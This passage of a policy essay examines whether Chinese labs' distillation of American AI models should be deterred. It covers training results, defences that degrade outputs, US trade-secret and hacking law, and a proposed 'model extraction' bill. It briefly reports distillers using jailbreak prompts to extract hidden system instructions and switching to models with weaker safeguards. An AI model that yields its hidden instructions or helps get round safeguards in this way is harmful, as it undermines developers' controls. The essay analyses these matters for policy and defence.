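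Companies now care more about agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks such as fixing a program. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) let a student model consult a stronger model while working, then trained the student to do without the advice. In the tests, every version of the student worked without the adviser.

| How the student learned | Score |
|---|---|
| Advice from the teacher, then training on the student's own attempts | 59.8 |
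| Advice from the teacher, then imitation of the student's advised responses | 55.4 |
| Training on the student's own successes, without a teacher | 52.1 |
| Advice and rewards for success, without the distillation step | 47.5 |

A student advised by the teacher scored 7.7 points higher than one that learned from its own successes. That difference is closer to what a government needs to know than the student's total improvement, because a rival that loses access to American models will keep training by other means. Good engineering also mattered, since consulting a stronger model helped little until the researchers found an effective way to train on the experience.

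In the same work, a student with 9 billion weights completed 30.3 per cent of the tasks in an outside test of software work, almost as many as a 35-billion-weight model of the same generation (30.6 per cent). The comparison makes the student look slightly better than it is, because the larger model uses only about 3 billion of its weights at a time.

A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Some researchers suspect that a small student can't learn well from a teacher that is much more capable. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found such effects in some combinations of teacher, student and task, although distillation improved the student in most of them. Lambert reports that open projects have struggled to switch to the strongest available teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model they wouldn't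 have expected. A rival can therefore spend heavily on outputs from the best American model and gain less than it expected.

A student model can surpass its teacher. Lambert cites a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes this largely to Anthropic having distilled Opus well. But Anthropic had full access to Opus, which a rival working through an API would not have.

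All the experiments with known sizes used student models much smaller than a frontier model, and a large model that already reasons well has less to learn from someone else's examples. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring "significant uplift" in programming, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the companies collected. It gives no scores or model sizes, so others can't compare this claim with the published experiments.

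Anthropic also warns that dangerous abilities may pass to a student model even when the exchanges contain little about weapons or hacking, because better general reasoning helps with those subjects too. A student that learns to solve problems from Claude's answers may not learn safeguards such as Claude's refusals unless its developer includes them in the training. A government worried about misuse might therefore object to distillation even when it gives a rival no commercial advantage.

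### Making answers less useful to a student

A developer can try to reduce a rival's gain by changing its model's outputs so that people can still use them but a student model trained on them learns less. Allouah and colleagues treat this as a game. The developer may alter the outputs, but not so much that paying customers notice a decline. The rival then chooses which outputs to train on.

Their defence, called Product-of-Experts, mixes the teacher's word probabilities with those of a small model that stands in for the rival's student:

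released probability ∝ (teacher's probability)^(1 − γ) × (stand-in's probability)^γ

The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1, and γ sets the strength of the defence. If the cat example used γ = 0.5, with the student as the stand-in, the probabilities of "sofa", "bed" and "roof" would change from 70, 20 and 10 per cent to 60.5, 25 and 14.5 per cent. The defence makes the teacher more likely to produce words to which the student would already have given a high probability, so the teacher's output reveals less of what only the teacher has learned.

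Allouah and colleagues compared this defence with an earlier one, antidistillation sampling, which steers the teacher towards words that should be unhelpful for training a student. They tested each defence against a student that weighted every example equally and one that gave more weight to the most useful examples. These are the results on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems.

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student weighting all examples equally | Student favouring useful examples | Time to generate answers |
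|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | About 57% | 57% | 1 × |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9 × |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6 × |

Both defences lowered the student's accuracy by only 5 to 7 points once it trained selectively on the teacher's answers, though they had looked strong before that. They also lowered the teacher's own accuracy by 5 or 6 points. The experiment did not let the student ask new questions or rewrite the answers, as real distillers could, so the defences may offer even less protection in practice.

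However, a defence that only slightly reduces what the rival gains may still help. The selective student scored 9 to 13 per cent below the undefended result. In the invented example of deterrence in the first section, a similar proportional cut in the rival's chance of success, from 80 to 70 per cent, was enough to make a failing threat work. The comparison is rough, because a test score is a poor measure of what a model is worth to a state.

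Hartman and colleagues tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by deleting "thought anchors" from the reasoning trace after the teacher had finished. These are sentences that strongly influence the rest of the reasoning, such as a decision to check a result. The teacher's answers didn't change, so its accuracy stayed at 54.7 per cent on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Students trained on the shortened traces did worse, and their performance generally fell further as more sentences were deleted. The defence also worked when an attacker asked each question four times and kept the longest response.

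Deleting sentences made the traces less useful to people who wanted to read the reasoning. A language model that judged the traces for coherence, fluency and completeness gave the original MATH traces 4.62. Removing up to 5 sentences lowered the score to 4.34, and removing up to 30 lowered it to 2.56. On the easier GSM8K problems, whose traces are shorter, the score fell from 4.89 to 1.06. A developer that already hides its traces would gain little from the method, which does not protect final answers or grades.

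Developers also try to detect and block distillers, but a rival they block may go elsewhere. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to collect examples of hacking skill from Fable, Anthropic's most capable publicly available model, and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. How well such defences protect the United States as a whole therefore depends partly on the least protected model that is good enough to distil.

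### Core strategy or useful supplement

In a September 2026 advisory that CyberScoop quotes, American security agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy for developing AI. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

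There is much less controversy over whether Chinese companies distil American models. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee in April that there was "strong evidence" that they do. The agencies infer the importance of distillation largely from its scale, but scale is a poor guide to the result, because a company may collect 10 million answers and find that most don't improve its model.

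DeepSeek's case suggests that distillation is not the main source of a rival's progress. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a legal commentary, notes that Anthropic's February report attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, far fewer than to Moonshot or MiniMax, yet DeepSeek's models were among the strongest in China. If distillation were the main source, one would expect the heaviest user to be furthest ahead.

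Anthropic's September report weakens this argument, because 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks is a large number. But the July traffic can't explain models that DeepSeek released before July. The February figure covered only the traffic that Anthropic had detected on its own models, and OpenAI had accused DeepSeek a year earlier of using its outputs. Neither count measures how much of DeepSeek's success came from distillation, so Sokhansanj's more cautious conclusion, that nobody yet knows, still holds.

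According to Lambert, a teacher model's answers are most useful early in fine-tuning, especially when a company enters a field where it has no good examples of its own. His example is a physics test on which American models were far ahead. Developers then spend a long time generating and filtering more data, followed by extensive reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the student model has to learn mostly from its own attempts, and producing them takes most of the computing power. Lambert expects distillation to contribute less as developers put more effort into this stage.

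In February he thought that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges could meaningfully improve a model's fine-tuning, and that buying outputs was one of the few ways a company short of chips could get the benefit of more computing power. Just Security reports that the Brookings Institution similarly thinks large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese companies approach American performance with far less computing power. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a 2026 essay, also accepts that frontier models' outputs give a very good start on reasoning, but argues that losing them would not greatly slow Chinese companies.

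The practice has spread widely, according to the Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2025 to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material before training smaller Qwen models on it. In 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems, and trained a small model to write such plans itself. Other documents described software that automates the process and specialist workers who prepare the material.

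A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because once an American model has answered a difficult question, a Chinese team can reuse the answer in training as often as it likes. Government documents also encouraged distillation, mainly as a way to put cheap, small models into factories, but did not tell companies to distil American models. Much of what Reuters found is therefore separate from the race to build the most capable model. A factory that runs a small model trained on GPT-4o's answers saves money and may need fewer advanced chips, but this doesn't bring China's best model closer to America's.

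The documents establish that distillation is common, but they provide much less evidence of how far behind its users would be without it. To find out, someone would have to train the same large model twice, with and without outputs from American models, and compare the results. Nobody has published such an experiment at frontier scale. Sokhansanj suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, should study the question before Congress adopts stronger measures.

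Calling distillation "core" is too strong on the present evidence. It can save a company time and money on particular skills, and can matter a lot to one that lacks data or chips, but the claim that it explains most of China's progress is based on volumes of traffic. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would cause a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories and milder for large technology groups with plenty of their own data.

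A rival can already distill a strong open-weight model, with access to its full probabilities and reasoning traces, so distilling a closed American model helps only to the extent that it adds to that. The advantage is greatest just after the closed model gains a new skill, and it shrinks as open models catch up. MiniMax behaved as if it understood this. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

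## Where existing law draws the lines

American law forbids breaking in to copy a company's weights or stealing its secret training methods, and both are usually crimes. It has no equivalent rule against distillation. A company that trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model has probably broken a contract, and may have committed a crime in getting the outputs, but whether the training itself is unlawful is an open question.

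This matters for deterrence because a government that punishes a recognised crime is applying a rule that also binds its own citizens. Allies will find that easier to support than a penalty for something American companies do to one another. At the trial in his case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Elon Musk acknowledged that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent. Sokhansanj recounts that Musk also said AI companies generally distil each other's models.

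### What counts as a trade secret

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. The owner must show that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and that the information is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The owner must also show misappropriation, which usually means that the defendant obtained the secret by improper means, or used it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone else had obtained it that way.

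Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breaking a duty of secrecy and electronic espionage. The Act expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent discovery. Suppose a restaurant keeps its sauce recipe in a safe. A competitor who bribes the cook for the recipe has misappropriated it, but a competitor is free to buy a meal and work out the ingredients by taste. If the restaurant pins the recipe to the dining-room wall, it is no longer a trade secret.

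The weights of a closed model easily meet this test. The file is valuable, the developer keeps it on guarded servers, and an intruder who copies it has used improper means. Reasonable measures needn't be perfect, so a developer whose defences can stop criminals would not lose its rights just because a state's hackers got through. The weights of open-weight models fail the test because their developers have published them.

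Training methods can meet the test too, but the owner has to identify each secret and show that it wasn't already common knowledge. American companies also sue each other over trade secrets. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that departing engineers had taken confidential hardware designs with them. OpenAI denies the allegation.

Outputs are the difficult case, because a developer sells them to anyone with an account.

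| What the rival takes | Is it secret? | Did the owner guard it? | Were the means improper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model's weights | Yes | Almost always | Yes, after a break-in or an employee's theft |
| Training methods | Only if unpublished and not widely known | Varies by company and by method | Yes for copied files, no for independent discovery |
| Ordinary outputs | Not individually | Not from customers | Disputed if the rival used false identities |

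Copyright does little to help the developer protect a model's outputs, because American copyright requires a human author. OpenAI's terms also assign the rights in an answer to the customer who asked for it, which makes it harder for OpenAI to sue over copying. Patents are also little help, because a student model can imitate its teacher's answers without using any patented method.

### Theft for a foreign state

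The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing trade secrets a federal crime and created two main offences. Ordinary trade secret theft carries up to 10 years in prison. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years and a fine of up to $5 million for an individual, but prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent.

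The benefit can be military or diplomatic as well as commercial. An "instrumentality" can be a company, but only one that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. Stealing for a private Chinese company therefore isn't economic espionage unless prosecutors can show an intended benefit to the state. They failed to show this in the case of former Google engineer Linwei Ding, although his convictions for ordinary theft stood. A red line that applied only to economic espionage would probably not have covered his conduct.

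The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, avoids that problem. It requires the president to identify and sanction foreign persons who have "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft of trade secrets" belonging to Americans. The theft must also be reasonably likely to cause, or have materially contributed to, a significant threat to the country's national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. The government can impose these sanctions without a conviction or proof that a foreign state benefited.

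Once the president has identified a company, he must impose at least five sanctions from a list that includes freezing its assets and adding it to the Entity List. He can waive them if he decides that a waiver is in the national interest. The word "benefitted" extends the Act beyond the thief, for instance to a laboratory that knowingly trains its models with a stolen method it bought from someone else.

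Congress didn't define "significant". The weights of a leading model would surely qualify, and a complete training system probably would. A single technique that competitors will discover within weeks might not. Distillation faces an obstacle before the question of significance arises, because the Act covers only trade secrets, no matter how large the campaign is or how much it threatens national security.

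### Whether distillation can be theft

Sokhansanj argues that distillation should not be called model theft. The distiller never obtains the weights or the source code, and Sokhansanj finds no other property it could have stolen, because copyright and patents don't fit and a model's ordinary answers aren't secret. He accepts that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's complete hidden reasoning or the probability of every possible next word, but says there is no evidence that they do. He adds that if every breach of a company's terms counted as theft, the word would have no limit.

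The opposing argument is about how the rival got the answers. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a Legal Layer newsletter article for software developers, accepts that reverse engineering is lawful, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Kewanee Oil* in 1974. But it argues that this freedom belongs to someone who owns a product outright, whereas an API customer has only a conditional licence. Courts have enforced contracts that ban reverse engineering. On this view, a customer who knowingly breaks such a ban loses the reverse-engineering defence, and one who also uses fake accounts and disguises where its requests come from has used improper means.

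Both sides discuss *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife kept a database of life insurance premiums and let the public look up individual quotes online. A hacker working for its competitors used a program to scrape about 43 million quotes. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that this could still be trade secret theft even though each quote was public, because taking enough quotes might amount to taking the secret database. After a further trial Compulife won on the scraping claim, and the appeals court upheld the result in 2024.

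The court relied partly on a 1970 case in which photographers flew over a DuPont chemical plant during its construction. The flight was legal and anyone in the air could have seen the site, but the earlier court held that the photography was improper because DuPont could not reasonably have been expected to put a roof over an unfinished factory.

*Compulife* helps an AI developer show that a very large number of lawful requests can add up to an unlawful taking, but it helps less in showing what the rival took. The scrapers in that case copied quotes from Compulife's own database. If a company asks Claude 16 million questions, the answers aren't entries from a hidden table, because the model computes each one on request. A student model trained on those answers ends up with different weights from Claude's. Legal Layer acknowledges this difference, and also that no court has tested the extension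 from databases to models.

Sokhansanj has the better argument on ordinary outputs. A trade secret claim requires both a secret and improper means, and the use of fake accounts can establish only the improper means. Legal Layer argues that the secret is the model's learned behaviour, which a rival extracts through the outputs. But developers routinely sell demonstrations of that behaviour to customers, who are generally free to publish what they receive. A customer's promise not to train on the outputs also doesn't oblige them to keep the outputs secret.

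His argument is weaker when a distiller gets something that customers aren't supposed to see. Some distillers have been accused of using jailbreak prompts, which are designed to defeat a model's restrictions, to obtain the hidden instructions that a developer gives its model. One company has sued for trade secret theft over jailbreaking, but the case settled before a court ruled on the claim.

Trade secret law is weakest against a company that trains on a model's answers that other people have posted online. The company has accepted no terms and evaded no controls. The developer would have to prove that the material was a trade secret and that the company knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained it improperly. By the time the company gets the data, other people may have cleaned it, mixed it with other material and renamed it.

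### False names and borrowed passwords

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court interpreted the second part narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. His department's rules forbade this, but the Court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database.

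The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down. If a user may open a file, opening it for a bad reason isn't a crime under this Act. If it were, the Court warned, the Act would cover "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as reading the news on an office computer against company policy. The Court left open whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

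Like Van Buren, a customer who opens an account in its own name and trains on the model's answers is allowed to obtain the information but uses it for a forbidden purpose. The developer can therefore close the account and sue for breach of contract, but a criminal prosecution would probably fail.

*United States v. Cuomo* shows that getting past a barrier matters even on a public website. The defendants entered other people's credentials on a state government's site to reach protected records, and a federal appeals court upheld their convictions. A company that distils a model through stolen customer accounts would be in much the same position.

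Most of the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic has described are harder to classify. If a reseller invents a name and Anthropic issues a new account, nobody has stolen a real customer's password, and Anthropic has in a sense granted the access itself, though only because someone lied to it. The case against a distiller is stronger after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had broken the Act when it kept using Facebook after a written demand to stop and got around a block on its IP address. The court also said that breaking a website's terms was not enough by itself to violate the Act.

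Sokhansanj therefore sees the hacking law as the most promising way to fight mass distillation, since it punishes false identities and evasion without turning a model's answers into property. As a deterrent, however, it is oddly matched to what a company gains. A company that collects 100 answers after a ban may have committed a crime, while one that openly collects 10 million, and gains far more, may only have broken a contract. Prosecutors would also struggle to get defendants in China into court, because the United States has no extradition treaty with China. An indictment would mostly restrict where the accused could travel and put the evidence on record.

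What European law allows also depends heavily on how someone got access. The EU's trade secrets directive permits reverse engineering but lets contracts forbid it. An EU copyright exception allows companies to mine text and data for commercial purposes, but only if they have lawful access and the owner hasn't opted out. Allies might therefore find a red line against deceptive access easier to adopt than one against distillation itself.

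### A bill against "model extraction"

Some members of Congress want to go further than existing law. In April 2026 Republicans on the House China committee were preparing a report that called on the Commerce Department to "treat model extraction as industrial espionage", according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The draft report also recommended referring cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution.

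That month Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, proposed H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. It defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also do at least one of the following:

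- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- break terms that specifically forbid using outputs to train or improve another model.

Any one of these is enough and the definition sets no minimum quantity, so it covers a foreign company that opens an account in its own name, pays its bills and trains a small model on a few thousand answers in breach of the terms. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic write those terms, so they could move part of the government's red line by changing them.

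The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology think tank, supports the bill's aim but considers the definition too broad for this reason. It thinks existing laws are probably inadequate against coordinated, state-linked extraction on an industrial scale. A narrower bill could keep the provisions on evasion and false credentials and drop the one on terms of service. It would no longer cover some customers who distil a great deal without deceiving the provider, but it would punish conduct that courts already treat as suspect.

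The definition may also be too narrow. The bill's opening statement lists model weights and architectures among the things that extraction attacks acquire, but the operative definition refers to "such querying". A hacker who copies a weight file doesn't query the model. Although the bill is named after model theft, on a literal reading it would leave the clearest case to the older laws.

Only foreigners can be "entities of concern". The term covers companies based in or controlled from China or Russia, and any other foreign person who carries out an extraction attack. A German start-up could therefore face sanctions for training on Claude's answers in breach of the terms, while an American competitor doing the same would face at most a lawsuit. The Chinese government could reasonably ask why the conduct is a national security threat only when foreigners do it. The best available answer is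 that the US government worries about who ends up with the capability, but that argument is about strategic competition and has little to do with theft.

The bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that had carried out such attacks, along with those that sell them fraudulent accounts. The State Department would publish a list of attackers. If a company was caught after that first assessment, officials would vote on whether to add it to the Entity List, so a company that stopped in time could avoid this penalty. The president could also choose to freeze the American assets of companies identified at any stage, including for earlier attacks.

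FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argues that it would close a loophole in chip export controls, since Chinese companies can distil American models instead of training their own. This argument assumes that distillation replaces a large part of training, which the available evidence doesn't establish. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would affect very few additional people and entities, and that the government would need the equivalent of five more full-time employees to run it.

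The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. In June Huizenga tried to attach a version of the bill to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). This version kept the original definition but put the Commerce Department in charge of the assessment and the public list.

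Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders agreed in early December to include three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment in the final defence bill. The model theft bill was not one of the three, and it appears not to have passed either chamber. If it isn't enacted before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026), it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

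Another proposal suggests that Congress hasn't decided what to forbid. The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced on 22 October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to define "AI distillation attacks" and write voluntary standards for preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

### Spying and countermeasures

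International law gives the United States less support than US criminal law does. No general treaty forbids spying in peacetime. Most states punish foreign spies at home while sending their own abroad, which makes it hard to show that they regard espionage as a breach of international law. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study by legal experts, concluded that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the methods a state uses may be.

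A break-in that damages a company's servers could violate the victim state's sovereignty, but governments disagree about whether one that only copies data does. World Trade Organization rules require members, including China, to let companies protect their trade secrets against dishonest commercial practices. But those rules cover the legal protection each member must provide, and don't clearly forbid a government from spying in another country.

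This affects which responses are lawful. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law but is permitted because it responds to another state's breach. Suppose American agents broke into a Chinese data centre and disabled a stolen model. If doing so violated China's sovereignty, the United States could try to justify it as a countermeasure.

A US countermeasure against China would have to meet conditions set out by the UN's International Law Commission in 2001. China must have committed an internationally wrongful act, either through its own officials or through people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. The response must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", must not involve force, and must aim to make China stop or repair the harm, not simply to punish it. The United States would normally have to call on China to comply first, and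 would have to end the measure once China did.

If a Chinese intelligence service copied a model's weights, the act would be attributable to China but might not break international law. If a private company distilled the model, the act might not even be attributable to China, since the state may have had no part in it. It is also hard to describe buying a model's answers under a false name as a breach of any duty that China owes the United States.

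Most of Washington's usual responses need no such justification. International lawyers use the term retorsion for unfriendly but lawful acts, such as refusing visas or expelling diplomats. Refusing to export chips is generally retorsion too, unless a trade agreement forbids it, and so are many sanctions of the kind the Treasury has threatened over distillation. The United States can therefore punish distillation without proving that China broke international law, but it can't present the punishment as enforcing a rule that China has accepted.

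### The promise of 2015

China did accept one relevant rule. In April 2015 President Obama signed an executive order allowing sanctions for serious cyberattacks, including the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. That summer the press reported that his officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. In September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two leaders announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage.

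The promise expressly included trade secrets and other confidential business information. The two governments also agreed to cooperate on cybercrime investigations and to hold regular talks between senior officials. It was a political commitment rather than a treaty, and it did not cover ordinary espionage, so each side could go on hacking the other for military or diplomatic secrets.

If Chinese intelligence hacked an American developer and gave the weights to a Chinese company to help it compete, that would break the promise. Taking the same weights for military use would not, at least as the promise is worded. The wording also wouldn't cover an employee walking out with a training recipe on paper, because that theft wouldn't be "cyber-enabled".

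The promise probably doesn't cover distillation by private companies either. It binds governments, so the United States would have to show that the Chinese government conducted or knowingly supported a campaign. Official Chinese documents encouraging factories to use distillation don't show this, since they contain no instruction to distil American models. The United States would then have to persuade others that the campaign was theft of intellectual property, which American lawyers dispute. "Confidential business information" might cover hidden reasoning traces, but it is a poor fit for answers that anyone can buy.

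Compliance with the promise is hard to measure. The American security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise and soon after American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. FireEye also cited Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces as a factor. Some of the remaining groups may have become better at hiding.

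By late 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of breaking its commitments on commercial hacking. That December prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies, allegedly carried out in association with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. Several American allies also condemned the campaign, and some of them cited China's commitments. China has made no such commitment to the United States on distillation.

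## Choosing what the threshold should depend on

Since neither American law nor a Chinese promise clearly forbids distillation, a government that wants to deter it must decide what counts as crossing the line. It could judge an act by what the rival took, how the rival got it, how much the rival took, whether a state was behind the act, how far the act helped the rival catch up, or whether the act was a crime. The same act often crosses the line under some of these tests but not under others.

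### Six possible tests

The simplest threshold depends on what was taken. A government could forbid rivals to take weights, unpublished methods and hidden reasoning traces, without restricting ordinary outputs. Any such list will have gaps. This one, for example, would not cover the chip designs in the Ding case. A thief can also change the form of what it stole. A company could run a stolen model for a month, train its own model on the answers and delete the stolen copy, leaving a finished model that contains none of the stolen weights.

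Officials sometimes name the offence without saying what a rival must not take. In July 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the administration supported open-source models but not "IP theft", according to PetaPixel's *The US is Concerned Over ‘IP Theft’ by Chinese AI Labs*. A Chinese developer couldn't tell from this whether paying for a model's answers counted as theft.

A test based on the means of access depends on whether the rival broke in, bribed someone, used a false identity or got round a ban, so nobody has to decide whether a model's answers can be stolen. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, relied on this test in an April 2026 memo. He accused Chinese campaigns of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection" and of jailbreaking models to expose proprietary information, as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government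 Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

Taken alone, the test would also cover a student in Shanghai who disguises her location to ask Claude about her homework. And it could miss a laboratory that distills a model through a reseller, because the reseller would do the lying. Anthropic describes resellers that run "hydra clusters", networks of fraudulent accounts that spread requests across its own API and other companies' cloud platforms.

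A minimum scale would exclude the student, but it is easy to stay below by spreading requests across many accounts. According to a news report carried by the radio station WDEZ, Anthropic said the traffic it attributed to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. If the accounts shared the work evenly, each made fewer than 860 exchanges a day, so a threshold of 1,000 a day per account would have missed the whole campaign.

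A limit on the total would catch it if someone could link the accounts, but it would also catch honest customers. A company whose 10,000 employees each ask 20 questions a day makes 50 million exchanges in a year of 250 working days, more than twice the number Anthropic attributed to Moonshot between May and July. The Shanghai researchers who trained a model on about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 would still fall far below any sensible limit.

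Who acted matters a great deal in diplomacy. The United States can hold China responsible for what Chinese intelligence officers do, but a private company's conduct is a weaker basis for accusing the state. Between these cases, a government might pay for a campaign, know about it or fail to stop it. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies said Chinese companies had distilled American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. That is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered the distillation.

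It makes more sense to use state involvement only to decide whom to punish. If the line covers only what a state orders, a government can avoid it by leaving the work to private companies, but if it also covers whatever a state tolerates, Washington becomes answerable for every American company it fails to police.

Washington cares most about the capability gap, and a rival can't evade a test based on it by switching from one kind of taking to another. But the effect on the gap appears months after the act, mixed with the results of the rival's own research. American officials have also described the effect differently. The September advisory called distillation the core of Chinese companies' strategy, whereas in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios had argued that distilled models' abilities might not hold up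 over time. Both could be right, but then the test's result would depend on when someone measures the gap.

A rival could also hide its progress by delaying the release of its best model, and an accuser could blame theft for any progress it disliked. An intruder who copied a weight file but never got it to run would escape punishment.

Illegality is the easiest test to defend in public, at least when the law is old and applies to everyone. But laws differ between countries, and spying that is a crime in the United States may be legal government work in the spy's own country. Congress could also extend the line by passing a new statute, which Beijing would be unlikely to accept as neutral. China's Commerce Ministry has already said that the American allegations of distillation lack a legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026)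 in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

### The tests applied to eight cases

To compare the tests, each needs a definite form. The numbers here are invented.

- Thing taken: did the rival get weights, unpublished methods or hidden reasoning?
- Means: did it break in, break a duty of secrecy, use a false identity or get round a technical barrier?
- Scale: did it take more than 1 million answers or 1 gigabyte of files?
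- Who acted: did a state carry out the act or order it?
- Capability gap: did the act bring the rival at least three months closer to the best American models?
- Illegality: would the act be a crime under existing American law?

In the two intrusions below, the hackers work for a foreign intelligence service. In the other cases, a private foreign company gets the material without orders from any state. The employee copies 20 pages. The company that exploits a software flaw gets 10,000 reasoning traces, and the companies that collect ordinary answers get 20 million each and use them for training. The verdicts are analysis, not rulings by a court or a government.

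| Case | Thing taken | Means | Scale | Who acted | Capability gap | Illegality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion that copies weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intrusion that copies only training code | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Employee who leaves with a recipe | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Queries through fraudulent accounts | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear |
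| Paid queries by a lawful foreign subsidiary | No | No | Yes | No | Unclear | Probably not |
| Purchased logs of other people's conversations | No | No | Yes | No | Unclear | Probably not |
| Hidden reasoning obtained through a software flaw | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Distillation of an open-weight model | No | No | Yes | No | Probably not | No |

All six tests give the same result only for the stolen weights. The test of what was taken and the test of how access was gained give different results only for fraudulent accounts, the case American officials complain about most. A government that cares only about what a rival took would let those campaigns pass, because the model's answers are on sale to other customers, while one that cares about deception would punish them.

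A threshold based on scale gives the opposite result from one based on what was taken in every case except the stolen weights, because secrets are small and ordinary answers are mostly useful in bulk. Lowering the limit to 5,000 answers would cover the hidden reasoning traces, but it would also cover almost every business customer. Scale is useful for excluding minor cases of deception, but it should play no part in judging a break-in.

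The training code would probably narrow the capability gap if the state has the chips to use it. The employee's 20 pages might be out of date within weeks, so their effect is unclear.

The employee's case also raises the question of whether the new employer is to blame. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take its secrets. If the US government sanctioned a foreign company just because an engineer it hired had brought secrets along, it would be applying a harsher rule than the judge applied to OpenAI. Evidence that the company asked for the files or knowingly used them would remove this objection.

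The Financial Times found that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and both American companies confirmed this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). The Pentagon lists the parent companies as having alleged links to the Chinese military, and Alibaba is challenging its listing in court. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* explains that the sales were legal because American export controls cover particular entities and locations and don't restrict Singapore. OpenAI said that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access".

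A company can sell access to its models without allowing distillation. Google's policies forbid it, and OpenAI has suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. But if a subsidiary buys answers in its own name and its parent trains on them, the parent learns as much as if it had obtained the same answers through fake accounts.

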